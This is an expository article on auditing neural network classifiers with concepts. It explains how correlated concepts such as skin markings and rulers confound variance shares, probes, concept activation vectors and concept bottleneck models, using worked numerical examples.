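# Dividing credit for a neural network's decision among correlated concepts

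## Concept audits and the problem of correlated concepts

A concept audit measures how strongly a trained neural network's output depends on each of a chosen set of concepts. Concepts are properties that people can name and label in the data, such as the patient's age, the scanner setting or a ruler lying next to a mole. Auditors mostly look for shortcuts, which are features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data and that the network learned to use instead of the signs of disease.

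Surgical ink is the standard example. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma network approved as a medical device in the European market. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without gentian violet marks on the skin. The ink reduced specificity, the fraction of benign moles that the network correctly classified as benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common in the melanoma images the network was trained on. When they cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%. This was higher than for the unmarked photographs, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink.

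The medical literature has many cases of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital site in chest X-rays, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, chest drains, and patients' sex, age and race. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found "wiring" among a model's top concepts for sorting normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The wires belonged to pacemakers and heart monitors, so they indicated that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

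One reason to audit a network with concepts, rather than with heat maps of the pixels that mattered, is that people read heat maps badly. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which fifty people judged whether a network was using the object in a picture or the caption printed beneath it. With heat maps, 52% judged correctly, compared with nearly all of them when they saw scores for the two concepts.

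Auditors can rarely photograph every lesion twice. More often, they have a finished network and a collection of existing images labelled by concept, such as whether each contains a ruler or a marking. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) defines this auditing dataset as labelled examples held out from training. The network processes each image in a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and the numbers a layer produces for an image are its representation of that image. An early layer may produce many thousands of numbers, but a network that answers a yes-or-no question ends with a single number, the score (also called the logit). The decision is "melanoma" when the score passes a threshold. The auditor looks for a statistical relation between the concept labels and either the numbers in some layer or the score.

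Concept audits can mislead when the labels are correlated. Rane and colleagues point out that clinical, demographic and socioeconomic variables are strongly interdependent in brain-imaging cohorts. If a network uses sex, an audit may produce false positives for income and body mass index, which correlate with sex but which the network does not use. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains that common audit methods measure association, so when concepts occur together, an association with one may be due to another. There is also a problem when the network does use both concepts. Even if the auditor knows exactly how it uses them, it is unclear how much credit each should get.

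### Correlation, coefficients and explained variance

Standardising a concept means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that its values have average 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts age in years and the presence of a ruler, for example, on a common scale. The correlation of two standardised concepts is the average, over all images, of the product of their values. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

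Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. R. A. Fisher introduced the term in 1918 and at the same time proposed to assign to causes "fractions or percentages of the total variance which they together produce" (quoted in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*). Claims that a concept accounts for n% of a network's behaviour derive directly from this proposal.

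The audit uses linear regression to approximate the network's score by a weighted sum of the concepts. Each weight, called a regression coefficient, is the change in the score that goes with a one-unit change in one concept while the other concepts stay fixed (Grömping, 2015, *Variable importance in regression models*). The variance of the weighted sum is the explained variance, and R² is the explained variance divided by the total variance of the score. An R² of 0.78 means that the concepts together account for 78% of the variance in the score across the auditing dataset. R² does not measure how well the network diagnoses melanoma, so a network that is wrong about every patient can have an R² of 1 if its score is exactly a weighted sum of the concepts.

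### A classifier with two concepts

Imagine a skin-lesion classifier whose score is exactly

score = 2 × (skin marking) + 1 × (ruler)

where both concepts are standardised and their correlation is 0.5. The classifier is hypothetical, and a bad one, since nothing about the lesion enters its score. Its merit is that there is nothing left to discover about how it works. Here is one auditing dataset of 1,000 images that fits the description, with a marking in 200 images and a ruler in 200:

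| Image shows | Number of images | Marking (standardised) | Ruler (standardised) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 720 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Marking only | 80 | 2 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ruler only | 80 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 120 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The average score is 0, so the variance is simply the average of the squared score. Squaring the formula gives

score² = 4 × marking² + 1 × ruler² + 4 × marking × ruler.

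Now average each piece over the images. The average of marking² is 1, because the concept is standardised, and the same goes for ruler². The average of marking × ruler is the correlation, 0.5. Hence

variance of the score = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7,

and anyone who squares the last column of the table and averages over the 1,000 images will also get 7. Because the two concepts determine the score completely, R² is 1 and the whole 7 is explained variance.

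The 4 comes only from the marking's coefficient, and the 1 only from the ruler's. For coefficients a and b and correlation ρ, the variance is a² + b² + 2abρ. The 2 is the last term, which Grömping's earlier article *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) calls the mixed term. It is a product of both coefficients and the correlation, so it is zero if any of them is zero. It arises because images with a marking also tend to have a ruler, so the two contributions push the score in the same direction, and nothing in the formula assigns it to one concept more than the other. Rules that statisticians use give the marking anywhere from 43% to 89% of the 7.

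If we leave out the mixed term and report 4 and 1 as fractions of the total variance, the fractions don't add up to 100%. With other data, a single fraction can even exceed 100%. At a correlation of −0.5, the mixed term would be −2 and the variance 3, so the marking's own term of 4 would be 133% of the variance.

When the two concepts are uncorrelated, there is only one way to divide the credit. The same classifier, run on 1,000 images of which 640 show neither concept, 160 only a marking, 160 only a ruler and 40 both, has a score variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The marking accounts for 80% of it and the ruler for 20%. Grömping's 2015 review covers the simple measures of importance, including the squared correlation with the response, the squared standardised coefficient and the loss of R² when a predictor is removed from the model. These measures all split R² identically when the predictors are uncorrelated,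 but give different results when they are correlated.

Engineers who study computer simulations can often set each input independently of the others. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives this as the reason why the standard variance-based measures assume independent inputs. Auditors of medical networks can seldom do this, because they use the photographs that hospitals already have.

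A share of variance describes a network together with a collection of images. The classifier has the same coefficients in both cases, but the variance to be divided is 5 in one dataset and 7 in the other. The biologist Richard Lewontin had a similar objection to dividing human traits between genes and environment, because the division depends on how genotypes and environments happen to be distributed in "the particular population sampled" (quoted in *Diversity and its causes*).

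### Too few data, or no single answer

Collinearity is correlation strong enough to make the contributions of concepts hard to tell apart, and the term covers two separate problems.

One difficulty is estimation. Images that show a marking without a ruler, or a ruler without a marking, make it possible to separate the two concepts statistically. The dataset with correlation 0.5 has 160 such images in 1,000. If the correlation were 0.95, with each concept still present in a fifth of the images, a dataset of 250 images would have just four, two of each kind. A dataset this small is realistic, since Rane and colleagues remark that concept labels are often available for only a few hundred samples. The score of a real network also varies for reasons that no concept on the list captures, and this variation would easily hide the concepts' separate effects in four images. For two predictors, correlation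 multiplies the standard error of a coefficient, which is the typical size of its sampling error, by 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.95. Offsetting it requires more data, about ten times as much at 0.95 as for uncorrelated concepts.

When the correlation is exactly 1, more images of the same sort don't help, because no image shows one concept without the other. A network that computes 2 × marking + 1 × ruler gives each of these images the same score as one that computes 3 × marking and ignores the ruler. Statisticians say that the coefficients are not identifiable. The auditor has to find or make images that show only one of the concepts.

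The other difficulty is one of definition, and it is the only one in the running example. The auditor knows both coefficients and can calculate the variance exactly as 4 + 1 + 2, but more images would not show how to divide the 2 between the concepts. In a 2007 article, Grömping complains that much of the literature is careless on this point. Grömping compares the values that different rules would approach as the sample grew without limit and finds that two leading rules in general approach different values, so two auditors who applied them without error to unlimited data would still disagree.

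Rane and colleagues conflate the two difficulties when they write that correlated variables share variance that "cannot be uniquely attributed to any one of them" and call this non-identifiability. The term is misleading unless the correlation is perfect, because the coefficients are otherwise identifiable, and so is each concept's share once someone has chosen a rule for computing it. Their own method, ICON, assigns shared variance to the concept that contributes most strongly, and they acknowledge that this rule is a convention.

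Du, Roeder and Wasserman argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) that the right rule for dividing credit depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting should treat shared information as redundant, because the remaining measurements will still supply it. Someone explaining a model may prefer to spread the credit over all the inputs that carry the information. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice of rule. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants an explanation but also wants to avoid blaming a concept that the network never used, and these aims can favour different rules. After reviewing the proposals for linear models in 2015, Grömping concluded that there was "still no convincing theoretical basis for them". *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) recounts that statisticians recommended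 in 2016 that analysts with dependent inputs use Shapley effects, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, and that Verdinelli and Wasserman objected in 2024 that dependence distorts these too.

The same problem arises when explaining a single patient's score instead of the variance across patients. Suppose a photograph with both a marking and a ruler scores 6. Attributing 4 of this to the marking and 2 to the ruler takes the average photograph as the point of comparison and lets one concept change while the other stays fixed. The numbers change if the comparison respects the correlation, so that removing the marking also makes a ruler less likely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that these two versions of an individual prediction's Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated,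 and that a researcher who does not specify which version they used "has reported an underdetermined quantity".

Audits nevertheless report percentages. Rane and colleagues attribute about 77% of the variance in a brain-age network's output to age. In a series of melanoma networks, which they trained on images with more and more artificial microscope-lens artefacts, the artefact's share of the score rises from about 0% to 43%. The two figures have different denominators. The 77% is a fraction of all the variance in the prediction, including about 22% that no listed variable explains, while the 43% is a fraction of the importance that the method gave to a list of nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. Both also depend on the convention for assigning shared variance. The question is which claims of the form "this concept accounts for n% of the decision" have a definite meaning, and what an auditor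 would have to add to the others to give them one.

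## How probes, concept vectors and concept bottlenecks mix up correlated concepts

Many concept audits report measures other than shares of variance. Some use probes, simple models that predict a concept from a layer's activations, and report how accurate the predictions are. Others use concept vectors, directions that represent concepts, and report how often the score would rise if the representation moved in that direction. Auditors also study concept bottleneck networks, which predict concepts first and then use them to predict the diagnosis, and read the final weights as credit. All three approaches can produce false positives when concepts are correlated.

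### Probes

A probe is a simple model, often a linear classifier, that the auditor trains to predict a concept from the representation at one layer. Without changing the network, the auditor runs labelled images through it, records the representation of each image at that layer, fits the probe to some of the images and measures its accuracy on the others. That accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the dataset of 1,000 skin images with correlation 0.5, 800 show no ruler, so a probe that always answered "no ruler" would be right 80% of the time.

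Suppose that another classifier ignores rulers, with score = 2 × marking, and that an auditor probes this score for rulers using the same images. Of the 200 images with a marking, 120 show a ruler, and of the 800 without a marking, only 80 do. Since the score depends only on whether there is a marking, the probe does best by answering "ruler" whenever there is one. This is right for the 120 images with both and the 720 with neither, or 84% of the total. The improvement looks small only because rulers are rare, so always answering "no ruler" would already be right 80% of the time. The probe detects 60% of the rulers and correctly answers "no ruler" for 90% of the images without one, an average of 75%, where guessing would average 50%. An auditor could easily conclude that the network uses rulers to compute the score that decides the diagnosis.

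Probes can mislead even without correlated concepts, because a layer may hold information that later layers never use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one architecture, a probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the network trained on ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

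Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. They also built an artificial task whose answer depended only on the first letter of two strings, and scattered the letter c through the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though it was less accurate on smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

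In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) more directly compared how accurately a probe detects a property with how much the model uses it. From the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, they deleted everything that a linear classifier could use to predict a given grammatical property. Their probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet deleting this information did not harm BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

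These figures are for words that BERT could see. When it had to fill in hidden words, as it did in training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Phrase boundaries mattered a little for this task, though far less than one might expect from a probe accuracy of 85%. Deletion also has trouble with correlated concepts, because removing one may remove others.

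Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe is more informative than a successful one. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. It can therefore do no better than chance even when the model is using the information, which Elazar and colleagues write is impossible.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) brings the auditor closer to measuring the network's use of a concept, because it lets the auditor test how the score responds. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. To make a CAV, the auditor collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, records the representation of each at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. The CAV is the list of weights.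 It defines a direction in the layer's representation, and images with the concept tend to lie further along that direction than images without it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy.

Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then measures how the score changes along this direction. For each image of a class, say melanoma, the auditor computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the score changes with each number in the layer. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products gives the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score changes as the representation moves along the CAV. The result for the whole class is

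TCAV score = (images of the class with a positive directional derivative) / (all images of the class).

Take the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler, and suppose that the layer under study holds just two numbers, the marking and the ruler. The gradient is (2, 1) for every image. The derivative is 2 along the marking's CAV, (1, 0), and 1 along the ruler's CAV, (0, 1). Both derivatives are positive for every image, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 100%. The ruler's TCAV score would still be 100% if its coefficient were 0.001 instead of 1. A TCAV score cannot be a share of credit, because it measures the direction of a concept's influence and how consistent that direction is across images, but not the size of the influence.

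Discarding the size also makes TCAV very sensitive to small errors in the CAV. For the classifier that ignores rulers, the gradient is (2, 0), and the correct CAV for the ruler, (0, 1), gives a derivative of zero. A CAV of (0.01, 1) points in almost the same direction, but it gives a derivative of 0.02 for every image and so a TCAV score of 100%. Users of the method guard against this by making many CAVs for a concept, each with different random comparison images, and testing whether their scores differ from those of random vectors. This test protects well against errors that vary from one CAV to the next, but not against a correlated concept that tilts every CAV the same way.

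### Two directions for one concept

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to using a classifier's weights as the direction, called a pattern-based CAV or signal CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the average representation of the images with the concept minus the average representation of the images without it. More generally, each entry of the vector is the covariance of one activation in the layer with the concept, divided by the concept's variance. Below, "regression CAV" means a CAV made from the weights of a linear classifier or regression.

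For an audit, the right direction is the one in which the representation would move if the concept changed and everything else in the image stayed the same. Either method can miss it. The 1,000 skin images, with a layer that holds the marking and the ruler as two separate numbers, show how the signal CAV goes wrong:

| Images | Average marking | Average ruler |
|---|---|---|
| With a ruler (200) | 1 | 2 |
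| Without a ruler (800) | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The signal CAV for the ruler is (1.25, 2.5), which has the same direction as (0.5, 1). It points partly towards markings because images with a ruler more often have markings. In the classifier that ignores rulers, the derivative along (0.5, 1) is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the unused ruler appears to raise the score in every image. The regression CAV is (0, 1), because the second number represents the ruler and those weights predict it best. The derivative along (0, 1) is zero, which is correct.

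If the score is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, the derivative along the signal CAV equals the covariance of the score with the concept, divided by the concept's variance. This is the slope from regressing the score on that concept alone. The signal CAV makes its mistake because this regression leaves out the other concepts. In such a layer, an auditor learns no more from the signal CAV than from a simple correlation between the concept and the score.

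Now suppose the layer's first number is ruler + brightness and its second is brightness alone, where brightness is uncorrelated with the presence of a ruler. Adding a ruler raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so the right direction is (1, 0). The signal CAV recovers this direction because images with and without rulers are equally bright on average. The regression CAV is (1, −1) because subtracting the second number from the first gives the ruler exactly. If the network's score is just the brightness, its gradient is (0, 1) and the derivative along the regression CAV is −1 in every image. An auditor using the regression CAV would report that rulers consistently lower the score, even though the score doesn't depend on them.

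The regression CAV is a set of weights for reading the concept off the layer's activations, and good weights cancel out whatever else is mixed in. Pahde and colleagues, following earlier work on brain imaging, call this other material a distractor, a term that covers both random noise and the signals of other concepts. The signal CAV is unaffected only by distractors that are uncorrelated with the concept, so a marking that tends to appear with a ruler can still distort the signal CAV for rulers.

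A regression in the opposite direction, predicting each number in the layer from all the concepts together, would give the right answer in both examples. But it would require a label for every concept correlated with the one under study, and an auditor who didn't think to label the markings would get the signal CAV again. Another remedy is to force the CAVs to be perpendicular to one another, but this changes what each direction represents.

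Pahde and colleagues tested the two kinds of CAV on images into which they could insert a concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a public collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the wing or the beak. They found the true direction by comparing the representations of the same picture with and without the concept. The signal CAV was closer to the true direction in all three datasets, at all 13 convolutional layers of one network. The regression CAV was better at separating images that contained the concept from those that didn't, which its classifier had been trained to do.

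In the bird pictures, the network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 50%. With signal CAVs, the score was as far from 50% as possible in all three architectures. With regression CAVs, it was closer to 50% in two of them. This is good evidence against relying on regression CAVs, but the other parts of each bird were random, which makes the experiment similar to the brightness example and favours signal CAVs.

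The researchers also retrained networks to become insensitive to an inserted artefact along its CAV. In one network, the share of heat-map relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the signal CAV and to 54% with the best regression CAV. The signal CAV did worse with a different network and the brightened X-rays, raising accuracy on images that all had the artefact to 67%, compared with 74% for a regression CAV. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the artefact's direction, and leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research. When Rane and colleagues correlated two inserted artefacts, both kinds of CAV assigned importance to the one that was absent from the network's training data.

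### Entangled concepts in trained networks

Nicolson and colleagues examined what happens when the training data contain a correlation. They generated three sets of images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network on each. In the first set, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together.

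The cosine similarity of two CAVs is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity, so the CAV for red also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

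The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class of striped triangles, which depends only on stripes and shape. In the network from the first version, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers. In the network from the second version, red also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this a false result because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used the colour. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red could still have raised the network's score for the class a little without changing any decision, and TCAV registers a positive effect of any size. The comparison of the two networks is suggestive, but a stronger test would have changed the colour of the triangles and measured the score for the class.

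Researchers disagree about whether related concepts should have similar vectors. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, treat similarity as desirable, since a model that has learned about birds should represent "yellow head" and "yellow neck" as related. In a set of handwritten digits where each digit always had its own colour, they found that the CAV closest to each digit's CAV was always that of its colour, and counted this as a success. But this similarity makes it harder to divide credit between digit and colour, because the closer two vectors are, the less a test along them can tell the concepts apart. The relations were also unreliable in harder data. When the researchers retrained networks from different random starting points, using bird photographs or simple drawn shapes, the CAVs nearest to a given concept's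 CAV often changed.

A concept's measured influence also depends on the choice of layer. For the class of solid red squares, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer and none at earlier ones.

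To see how common this was, they calculated a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the generated shapes and 0.87 for ImageNet. The score was 0.5 or less in 23% of cases for the shapes and 14% for ImageNet, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They also proved that a CAV at one layer can have exactly the same effect as a CAV at a later layer only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet.

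Their medical example is close to the hypothetical classifier. They trained a melanoma network on public skin images and made CAVs for twelve clinical signs and three possible shortcuts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). With random comparison images, the classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Using comparison images in which experts had marked the sign as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%, but then the CAVs for opposite signs became similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones and zero or negative similarity with all the others, probably because the two shared comparison images. They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could support a meaningful TCAV score.

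The shortcuts were easier to recognise, with accuracies of 80–90%. Even so, the ruler appeared to count towards a melanoma diagnosis at one layer and against it at another, although the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy. There was no good reason to prefer either layer, so the audit left it unclear whether rulers mattered.

### The same concept in different photographs

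Using different photographs can change a concept's CAV even when the network stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from the ADE20k photo collection and one from the Pascal collection. The average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1. The CAVs for "rock" had a similarity of −0.024, although each could pick out rocks well in its own collection.

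The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The way CAVs are estimated probably contributes too. When a layer has hundreds of numbers, many of them correlated, very different sets of weights can predict a concept almost equally well, and training may produce any of them. This is collinearity among the network's own numbers instead of the auditor's labels. CAVs can therefore have low similarity even if the network represents rocks the same way in both collections.

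The same problem arises when the auditor doesn't use the network's layers. Ramaswamy and colleagues also predicted the network's answers directly from the concept labels, using a regression that favours short lists of concepts. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The network was the same in both cases, but the regression can use only labelled concepts, and it gives weight to those that accompany hockey arenas in the dataset's photographs. They recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. This makes the explanation more relevant, but it also preserves the correlations in the training data, which are the ones most likely to have produced a shortcut.

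### Concept bottleneck models

Probes and CAVs are applied to existing networks, whereas a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the concepts built in. One part of the network, the concept predictor, takes the image and computes a value for each concept on a list. Another part, the label predictor, computes the diagnosis from these values alone. The label predictor is usually very simple, often a weighted sum, so its weights seem to show how much each concept contributes to the diagnosis.

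A concept bottleneck's weights show how much each predicted value counts towards the score. In a bottleneck version of the running example, the score might be 2 × (predicted marking) + 1 × (predicted ruler). If the concept predictor never learned to recognise rulers and the correlation is 0.5, its best linear guess for the standardised ruler is 0.5 × marking. The score is then 2 × marking + 0.5 × marking = 2.5 × marking. Laying a ruler next to the mole would not change the score, even though the predicted ruler has a weight of 1.

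In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher found that a concept predictor can report one concept by detecting another that correlates with it. They generated pictures of six kinds of solid shape and varied the correlation between two of them, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces). Then they tested the predictor on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Its accuracy for the torus stayed high at every level of correlation. Its accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. With a correlation of 1, the predictor was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time, because it had learned to recognise the ring and reported both shapes whenever a picture contained one.

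It is hard to predict which concepts the predictor will learn badly. When cubes and spheres were perfectly correlated, it learned both badly, with accuracies of 66% and 78%. When cubes always came with a torus, it failed to learn cubes, and its accuracy for cylinders fell to 77% even though cylinders were uncorrelated with either shape. One suggested explanation is that cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network did not develop because training did not require it to recognise cubes. Training a separate network for each concept largely prevented this spillover, but not the confusion within the correlated pair.

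An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately on images that show both or neither of two concepts and on images that show only one. In the skin dataset, a predictor that predicts "ruler" whenever there is a marking is 84% accurate overall, because it is right on all 840 images with both or neither and wrong on all 160 with only one. On real bird photographs, the researchers found the same kind of gap, though much smaller, and it was widest for strongly correlated concepts. When they edited the bill out of a bird photograph, the predictor still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence.

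Accuracy improved when training gave extra weight to images that show only one of the concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, accuracy for the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method cannot help when the correlation is perfect, because then there are no such images.

Correlated labels are not the only reason why predictors look in the wrong place. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, asked whether a concept's predicted value depends only on the part of the image where the concept is. They used three tests:

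- They altered everything outside the concept's region in whatever way would change the prediction most.
- They searched the dataset for another image with the same true value of the concept and the most different prediction.
- They covered the concept's own region, which should change the prediction, and then the region of an unrelated concept, which should not.

Many of the models did not rely only on the right region, even in artificial datasets with no shortcut to learn. Some of the tests give stronger evidence than others. Deliberately altering images can produce ones that no camera would take, as the paper acknowledges, and many networks are vulnerable to such alterations. The search through the dataset takes the worst case, so one badly misjudged image can give a concept a poor result. Covering regions of the image is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but someone has to mark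 where each concept is.

A bottleneck can mislead even when its concept predictions are all correct. Most models pass on a soft value between 0 and 1, the confidence that a concept is present, instead of a yes or no. This value can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the value for "ruler" is 0.1 in images without a ruler, 0.7 in images with a ruler and a harmless mole, and 0.9 in images with a ruler and a melanoma. If values above 0.5 count as "present", every ruler prediction is correct. But a label predictor that computes 10 × (value − 0.8) gives +1 to the melanomas photographed with a ruler and negative scores to all other images. The large weight on "ruler" makes the model appear to use the ruler as a shortcut, although much of what the weight responds to is the lesion itself.

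Heidemann and colleagues review earlier work that found this kind of leakage first in models whose two parts were trained together, and later in models with soft concept values generally. Training the parts separately is therefore not enough to prevent it. Passing on only yes-or-no values would prevent leakage through soft values, but it would not stop a predictor from outputting "ruler" in response to a marking.

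Even with perfect concept predictions and no leakage, knowing a bottleneck's weights would not settle how to divide the mixed term.

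## Importance alone and importance given the other concepts

Importance alone is the variance a concept explains when it is the only predictor. Importance last is the extra variance it explains once all the other concepts are in the model. An auditor can calculate both without deciding which concepts get credit for the mixed term.

In the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 and the score has a variance of 7. If the auditor knows only the marking, the best linear guess for the ruler is 0.5 × marking, so the best guess for the score is 2.5 × marking. The variance of this guess is 2.5² = 6.25, which is 89% of 7. If the auditor knows only the ruler, the best guess for the score is 2 × 0.5 × ruler + 1 × ruler = 2 × ruler, which has a variance of 4, or 57% of 7. The two percentages add up to 146%.

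The ruler alone explains 4 and both concepts together explain 7, so the marking contributes 3, or 43% of the total, when it is added last. The ruler contributes 7 − 6.25 = 0.75, or 11%, when it is added last. The two shares add up to only 54%.

Grömping gives formulas that show where the excess and the shortfall come from. For coefficients a and b and correlation ρ, the importance of the concept with coefficient a is

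alone: a² + 2abρ + b²ρ²
last: a²(1 − ρ²).

When the marking is measured alone, it receives its own term of 4, the whole mixed term of 2 and a quarter of the ruler's own term. The ruler measured alone also receives the whole mixed term, so adding the two importances counts that term twice. When each concept is measured last, given the other, neither receives any of the mixed term, and each loses a quarter of its own term because the other concept predicts a quarter of its variance.

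Both measures date back to at least 1968, when Darlington surveyed the subject. He called a predictor's correlation with the response its "validity" and its importance when added last its "usefulness". The t-tests that regression software prints for each coefficient rank predictors by usefulness. Machine-learning researchers now call the two measures marginal and conditional importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines marginal importance, for any kind of model, as how much a variable improves prediction when used alone, and conditional importance as how much it improves prediction when added to all the others. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, concentrates on conditional importance but notes that it is much harder to estimate.

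Someone who wants to flag photographs that will probably get a high score, and can check each one for only a single concept, should choose the concept with the greatest importance alone. Importance last is more useful to someone who has already accounted for markings and wants to know whether rulers matter too.

### Commonality analysis

Commonality analysis reports the shared variance as a separate item and doesn't assign it to any one concept. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, trace the method to the 1960s. In the running example, 43% is unique to the marking, 11% is unique to the ruler and 46% is common to both.

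The common part is 3.25, which is more than the mixed term of 2. It also includes the quarter of each concept's own term that the other concept predicts, which is 1 for the marking and 0.25 for the ruler. In general, the common part is 2abρ + ρ²(a² + b²). If a and b have opposite signs, it can be negative. The table shows four classifiers on the same 1,000 images, with a correlation of 0.5:

| Score | Variance | Marking alone | Marking last | Ruler alone | Ruler last | Common part |
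|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × marking + ruler | 7 | 89% | 43% | 57% | 11% | 46% |
| 2 × marking | 4 | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| marking − ruler | 1 | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | −50% |
| 2 × marking − ruler | 3 | 75% | 100% | 0% | 25% | −25% |

When the score is marking − ruler, it is 0 for images with both or neither, 2.5 for those with only a marking and −2.5 for those with only a ruler. Each concept alone predicts the score poorly, but the two together determine it exactly. Each therefore explains more when added after the other than it does alone, and the unique parts sum to 150%. A common part of −50% brings the total back to 100%. This negative part is a correction to the sum, so it can't be pictured as an overlap between two areas.

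An auditor who relies on importance alone would miss the ruler's effect in the last row. Adding a ruler to any photograph lowers the score by 2.5, yet images with and without a ruler both have an average score of 0. Rulers usually appear with markings, which raise the score by just enough to offset the ruler's effect on the average. Nathans and colleagues call a predictor like this, with a large coefficient but almost no correlation with the response, a suppressor.

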